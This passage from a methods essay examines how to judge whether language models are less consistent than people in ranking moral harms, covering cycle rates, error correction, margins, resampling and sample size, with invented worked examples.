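People would also find this test extremely hard. Someone who prefers all seven versions to the unrelated outcome, and chooses each with probability 0.95, would fail about 98% of the time through random error if they answered each question 20 times. Even with a probability of 0.99, they would fail 69% of the time. The researchers ran the models at temperature 0, which removes most of this noise, so the models' failures need another explanation. But a human score on the same test would be uninformative unless the test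 allowed for error.

Ajayi and colleagues found no clear benefit from size. With reasoning off, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models passed in 25% of cases, the middle one in 54% and the largest in 41%. Turning reasoning on raised those rates to 58%, 74% and 59%, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 80% to 71%. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites another recent study, by Tak and others, in which models that reasoned longer came closer to satisfying transitivity and other axioms of rational choice. The five models in the moral study might therefore have done better with reasoning on.

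### A misleading contrast with the war study

Combining unrelated studies can easily produce a larger gap between people and models. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) tested 39 models for GARP, the consistency axiom that most people satisfied when choosing how to end a war. Two models (5%) were more consistent than 99% of simulated respondents who chose at random. In the war study, 94% of people made seven violations or fewer, compared with only 1% of random respondents.

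The tasks share little beyond the axiom. People chose from at most seven options, each described by two numbers. The models chose from 100 randomly drawn options, each a combination of answers to five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Seror points out that the list may not include the answer a consistent respondent would want, which can force a violation. People might do badly on the models' task too.

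The result is also weak evidence of which models are consistent. Seven of the 39 models passed at the more lenient 5% level, where about two would pass by chance. One of the seven was a very small version of Llama 3.2, while many larger models failed.

### Why agreement on the Moral Machine is not transitivity

Many studies compare models with people on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, but most measure how often the two make the same choices. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models in 107 languages. It reduced each model's answers to six percentages, such as how often the model spared the younger person or the larger group, and compared these with human averages. Most models did not match people well.

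A percentage like this can hide a cycle. The age dilemmas use three groups: children, adults and the elderly. Suppose a model always spares children over adults, adults over the elderly, and the elderly over children. If the three pairs appear equally often, it spares the younger side in 67% of dilemmas. A model that spares the younger side two thirds of the time in each pair also scores 67%, but its usual choices form a ranking. If the human average were 67%, both models would agree perfectly with people on age by this measure.

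Low agreement doesn't imply cycles either. A model that always spared the older person would disagree with most people but never give a cyclic answer. So the poor alignment that Jin and colleagues report doesn't show whether the models are less consistent than people.

Researchers could count cycles in the models' answers among the three age groups, the three levels of social status, and the three levels of fitness. Measuring the human rate would require individual people's answers to all three pairs in a triple, which country averages don't provide.

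### What a matched comparison would take

Wasson and colleagues compare the models' averaged rankings with those of most of the 28 people, but they don't try to determine whether models are more or less transitive than people. The two studies are still nearly matched, because both use the same seven principles and test the same three forms of transitivity.

Researchers could remove part of the mismatch without new data from people or models. They could draw answers at random from the published model probabilities, as many per pair as each person gave, and combine them over scenarios and orders in the same way as the human answers. They could then run the human study's statistical test on these simulated respondents to see how often each model passes with the same allowance for error. Repeating the analysis separately for each order would show how much the result depends on position.

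Comparing cycle rates requires people to answer the same questions as the models. The six blocks contain 126 pairs in total, which would take a person about 46 minutes at the pace of the kidney study, or twice that if each pair were shown in both orders. It would be easier to give each person one block in both orders, or 42 questions. Each pass would give a cycle rate based on single answers, which could be compared with the rate calculated from the model's probabilities, and the changes between passes would show how strongly order affects people. If people changed 10% to 20% of their answers, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek would look at least as consistent between orders as people, and the other three models would look much less consistent.

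The recurring cycle about the mayor's speech, the bulldog insult and the general would make a cheap pilot study. A few hundred people could compare each pair of these violations in both orders, which would take each person a couple of minutes. If many of them gave the same cycle in both orders, the cycle would seem to come from the scenarios and to affect both people and models. If almost nobody did, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek would have at least one cycle that people rarely give.

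## Deciding whether a model is worse than people

To judge whether a model is worse than people at comparing the same pairs of harms, researchers have to decide what kind of difference counts and how large it must be. They should make most of these decisions before they see any answers.

### The steps in order

1. Fix the harms, the wordings and the rule for counting triples, so that people and the model face matching questions. This is practical even on a large scale. *CogGym* (2026) describes a common format for 258 experiments from 100 papers, which its developers used to compare 50 language models with people.
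2. Choose the human unit, which for most claims about consistency is one person.
3. Ask people and the model about every pair at least twice, with the same changes of wording and position.
4. Calculate raw cycle rates from one pass through the questions at a time.
5. Estimate each pair's error rate from how often the answers to it changed.
6. Calculate the noise-implied cycle rate from those error rates and subtract it from the raw rate.
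7. Apply one statistical test to both, using equally many answers per pair. The right test depends on what the model is for. Wasson and colleagues suggest the high-certainty test for high-stakes settings where a protocol calls for a single ordering, and the random utility test for a model whose many users have different moral commitments.
8. Find where the model falls among individual people.

Recent guidance on AI evaluation supports several of these steps, although most of it concerns tests of ability, in which some answers are better than others. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends defining what a test measures before running it and using statistically robust human baselines. It does not cover tests of how models tend to behave, which include moral comparisons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues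 (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It requires developers to report how many people formed the baseline, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had, how uncertain their results are, and how their test differed from the model's. For moral comparisons, participants' ages and countries probably matter more than their qualifications.

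A benchmark's official answers can't replace a human baseline, because people often disagree with them. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks, each with one official answer. On average, 70% of people's responses matched the official answers, and the figure was 72% for questions about whether an act was morally permissible. They recommend comparing models with the full distribution of human answers and collecting a similar number of answers from models and people.

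They also distinguish "human-like" models, which make the errors people make, from "human-level" models, which perform as well as people. Calling a model worse than people is a claim about its level. A model could be human-level without being human-like if it gave as few cycles as people do, but on entirely different triples.

### Equal cycle rates with different causes

In this invented example, 100 people compare seven harms and answer all 21 pairs twice. Two models, one steady and one noisy, answer the same questions in many pairs of separate conversations, so they can't copy their earlier answers. For now, every pair of harms is equally hard to compare.

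| | People | Steady model | Noisy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cycle rate | 8% | 8% | 13% |
| Flip rate | 20% | 2% | 28% |
| Error rate | 11% | 1% | 17% |
| Noise-implied cycle rate | 10% | 1% | 14% |
| Raw rate minus noise-implied rate | −2 points | 7 points | −1 point |
| Cycles expected to recur in a second pass | 8% | 86% | 10% |

People and the steady model both give cycles on 8% of triples, an average of 2.8 out of 35. Random error could account for all of the human cycles but only about one in eight of the steady model's. The model's cycles are therefore systematic, and nearly all of them should reappear when the researchers repeat the questions.

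*CogBattery* (2026), which compares 54 models with people on 13 psychological tasks, gives an example of how similar results can hide different errors. In a memory task, models tended to respond wrongly to misleading items, as people do, but they also responded wrongly to ordinary items much more often than people did.

Subtraction slightly understates how many triples are truly cyclic, because errors can also hide a cycle. If n is the noise-implied rate, a transitive triple looks cyclic with probability n. A truly cyclic triple gives a cycle only if the respondent makes no mistakes or gets all three answers wrong. With an error rate of e on every pair, the probability of this is (1 − e)³ + e³, which equals 1 − 3n. If a share c of triples are truly cyclic, the raw rate r is

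r = (1 − c)n + c(1 − 3n)

and therefore

c = (r − n) / (1 − 4n)

For the steady model, this gives 0.07/0.96, or 7.3% of triples. The correction is larger for noisy respondents. If people's cyclic rate were also 7 percentage points above the rate expected from noise, which is 10% for them, about 12% of their triples would be truly cyclic.

By the same formula, if people had the steady model's cyclic preferences as well as their own error rate, they would give cycles on about 14% of triples, well above the 8% in the example.

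The human result is less clear if some pairs are harder than others. In the earlier example with errors concentrated on neighbouring harms, the average flip rate was also 20%, but noise produced cycles on only 4.9% of triples. That would leave about 3 points of the human rate unexplained. The steady model's result is more secure, because noise would produce cycles on only 4.3% of triples even if all the model's flips fell on the pair of the worst and least bad harms, where errors cause the most cycles.

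Researchers may also want to know how strong the remaining cycles are, since a cycle count gives a 51% preference the same weight as a 99% one. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) describes a way to split preferences into a part that fits a ranking and a part that is cyclic. For example, a respondent might prefer x to y with strength 2, y to z with strength 2, and x to z with strength 1. From x to y to z and back to x, the strengths add up to 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Subtracting a third of this total from each step leaves strengths of 1 for x over y, 1 for y over z, and 2 for x over z, which fit a ranking exactly. The respondent's preferences have a cyclic part even though their answers form no cycle, so researchers can use this measure alongside the cycle rate but not in its place.

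### More cycles from noise alone

The noisy model gives cycles on 13% of triples, compared with 8% for people. But at its flip rate, random error alone would produce cycles on 14%, and only about a tenth of its cycles should recur. The evidence shows that this model answers less reliably than people, but not that its preferences are cyclic.

A user could reduce the noisy model's cycles by asking each question in five wordings and taking the more frequent answer. If errors in different wordings are independent, this would lower its noise-implied cycle rate from 14% to about 3.5%. The steady model would still have cycles on about 7% of triples, because it would give the same cyclic answers in nearly every wording.

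For a user who asks each question once, the noisy model is still the worse of the two.

### Setting the margin in advance

With enough data, even a difference of 0.1 percentage points becomes statistically significant, so researchers need to decide how large a difference counts as worse. Seven harms form 35 triples, so a natural margin is one extra cycle, or about 3 percentage points. A hospital that wants a firm ranking of treatments might choose a smaller margin.

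The verdict depends on the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the model and people. If the whole interval lies above 3 points, the model is worse. If it lies entirely below 3 points, the model is not worse by an amount that matters. If it includes 3 points, the result is inconclusive.

With 100 people whose individual rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, the interval extends about 1.6 points either side of the estimate. The noisy model's raw rate is worse than the human rate, because its difference of 5 points has an interval from 3.4 to 6.6. The steady model's interval runs from −1.6 to 1.6, so its raw rate is not worse. With only 28 people, the noisy model's interval would run from 1.9 to 8.1. Its rate would still be significantly higher than the human rate, but the study couldn't show that the difference exceeded the margin.

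A margin chosen after seeing the results can produce almost any verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier procedure with bounds fixed in advance. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say what results would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered these conditions beforehand. The excess over noise needs its own margin, because a 3-point difference in systematic cycles has different consequences from a 3-point difference in raw cycles.

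Testing many models also makes a false positive more likely. If ten models were exactly as consistent as people and each independent test had a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one model would seem different about 40% of the time. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, corrects for this by adjusting the results of every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

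### Why triples need resampling

Each pair of harms belongs to five of the 35 triples, so one mistake can create several cycles. A person with a consistent ranking and an 11% chance of error on every pair would give the same cycle in both passes on three or more triples about 3% of the time. The figure would be only 0.3% if triples were independent, but repeating a single mistake about two very different harms can produce up to five recurring cycles.

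Results from the same person's triples are also correlated, since some people are more careful than others. If researchers treated 3,500 triples from 100 people as independent, they would get a margin of error of 0.9 points around the 8% rate, instead of the 1.6 points above.

Resampling deals with both problems. A computer draws 100 people at random from the sample, allowing repeats and keeping all of each person's answers together, then recalculates everything, including the error rate for each pair. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Recalculating the error rates matters because they are uncertain too. When 100 people answer a pair twice and 20% change their answer, the margin of error for that pair's flip rate is about 8 percentage points.

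The choice of harms is another source of uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates performance on the questions in a test from performance on the wider range of questions they represent. In NIST's data, some models differed significantly on the test questions but not on the wider range. A study with one set of seven harms can establish only how a model compares with people on those seven.

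To generalise, researchers need several sets of harms and should resample whole sets. Resampling single harms is a problem because it can draw the same harm twice and pair it with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases, because answers to paraphrases of one question aren't independent.

The comparison is more precise if the model and people answer the same sets, because researchers can calculate the difference within each set before averaging. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this method for comparing two models. It also advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variation in a model's answers. In a study of cycles, that would remove the noise the study is trying to measure.

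### How many people a study needs

Researchers should calculate the power of a study before recruiting anyone. For a comparison of raw rates, the number of people needed for 80% power is roughly

(2.8 × s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation of individual cycle rates and d is the distance between the true difference and the margin. With s at 8 points, showing that a model with the same rate as people is not worse by 3 points takes about 56 people. Showing that a model is worse by more than 3 points, when the true difference is 5, takes about 126. With 28 people, the number tested in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, the distance would have to be at least 4 points.

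Adding people doesn't reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of harms. If the difference between the model and people varies between sets of harms with a standard deviation of 6 points, six sets leave a margin of error of about 6 points however many people take part. Researchers who want to generalise may therefore gain more from new harms than from new participants.

No simple formula gives the power to detect systematic cycles, but researchers can estimate it by simulation. They simulate consistent respondents with realistic error rates, add the smallest number of systematic cycles that would matter, and run the whole analysis on the simulated answers. The power is the share of simulations in which the analysis detects the added cycles. Repeating the simulations without the added cycles shows how often the analysis gives a false alarm.

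Comparing the model with itself is a useful check on real data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a test, in which two samples from one model should show no difference. Researchers can also compare two random halves of the human sample. If the halves often appear to differ by more than the margin, the study is too small or the analysis is wrong.

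### Placing the model among individuals

If 12 of the 100 people have a higher cycle rate than the noisy model, the best estimate is that 12% of the population does, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 20%. If 3 of only 28 people had a higher rate, the estimate would be similar (11%), but the interval would run from 4% to 27%.

A person's cycle rate in one pass depends partly on luck. If everyone had an error rate of 11% on every pair, the average cycle rate would be 10%, but about 18% of people would give no cycles. A model's average over hundreds of conversations doesn't vary in this way, so comparing it with single human passes exaggerates how many people are clearly better or worse. A fairer comparison uses one pass from each and reports how often a randomly chosen person gives more cycles than the model does in a randomly chosen conversation.

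### Mistakes that change the verdict

| Mistaken comparison | How it shows | Effect on a model with an 8% cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| With a majority ranking | The human rate is close to zero, with no figures for individuals | The model looks far worse than people who also average 8% |
| With coin flips | The benchmark is 25%, or 33% or 50% if the study drops some triples | The model looks very consistent, as nearly everyone would |
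| With screened respondents | The analysis includes far fewer people than the researchers recruited | The model may look worse than people although it matches the public |
| Across different items | The human rate comes from another study or another set of triples | The model looks better or worse depending on whose triples were harder |

If researchers publish individual answers, readers can easily correct most of these mistakes by calculating each person's rate, putting excluded participants back and limiting the comparison to shared triples. If only summary figures are available, the clearest warning sign is that they don't include how much the rate varies between people, because readers can't tell from a single number how many people would do worse than the model.

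### What each meaning of "worse" allows

| Meaning of "worse than human" | Steady model | Noisy model |
|---|---|---|
| More cycles in raw answers | Not worse | Worse |
| More cycles than random error explains | Worse | No evidence that it is worse |
| Fails a transitivity test that most people pass | Fails | Passes |

The second row shows that the steady model has cyclic preferences on these harms. It doesn't show that people have none, because their cycles may just be harder to distinguish from noise.

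The third row needs a test that suits respondents with different error rates. One option is to count the triples on which a respondent gives the same cycle in both passes. The respondent fails if random error at their own rate would produce that many recurring cycles less than 5% of the time. A person with an 11% error rate would need three recurring cycles to fail, while the steady model would need only one. If 4 of the 100 people failed, about as many as expected by chance, the 95% interval for the failure rate in the population would run from about 2% to 10%. A researcher could then say that the steady model fails a test that at least 90% of people pass.

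However, someone with the steady model's cyclic preferences and an ordinary human error rate would average only about 1.5 recurring cycles, and so would usually pass. To remove the advantage people get from their higher error rate, researchers can randomly change the model's answers until their error rate matches the human one, then test them again. If the model now usually passes, the difference in failure shares came largely from its lower error rate. Asking people the questions more than twice would also make their systematic cycles easier to distinguish from random ones.
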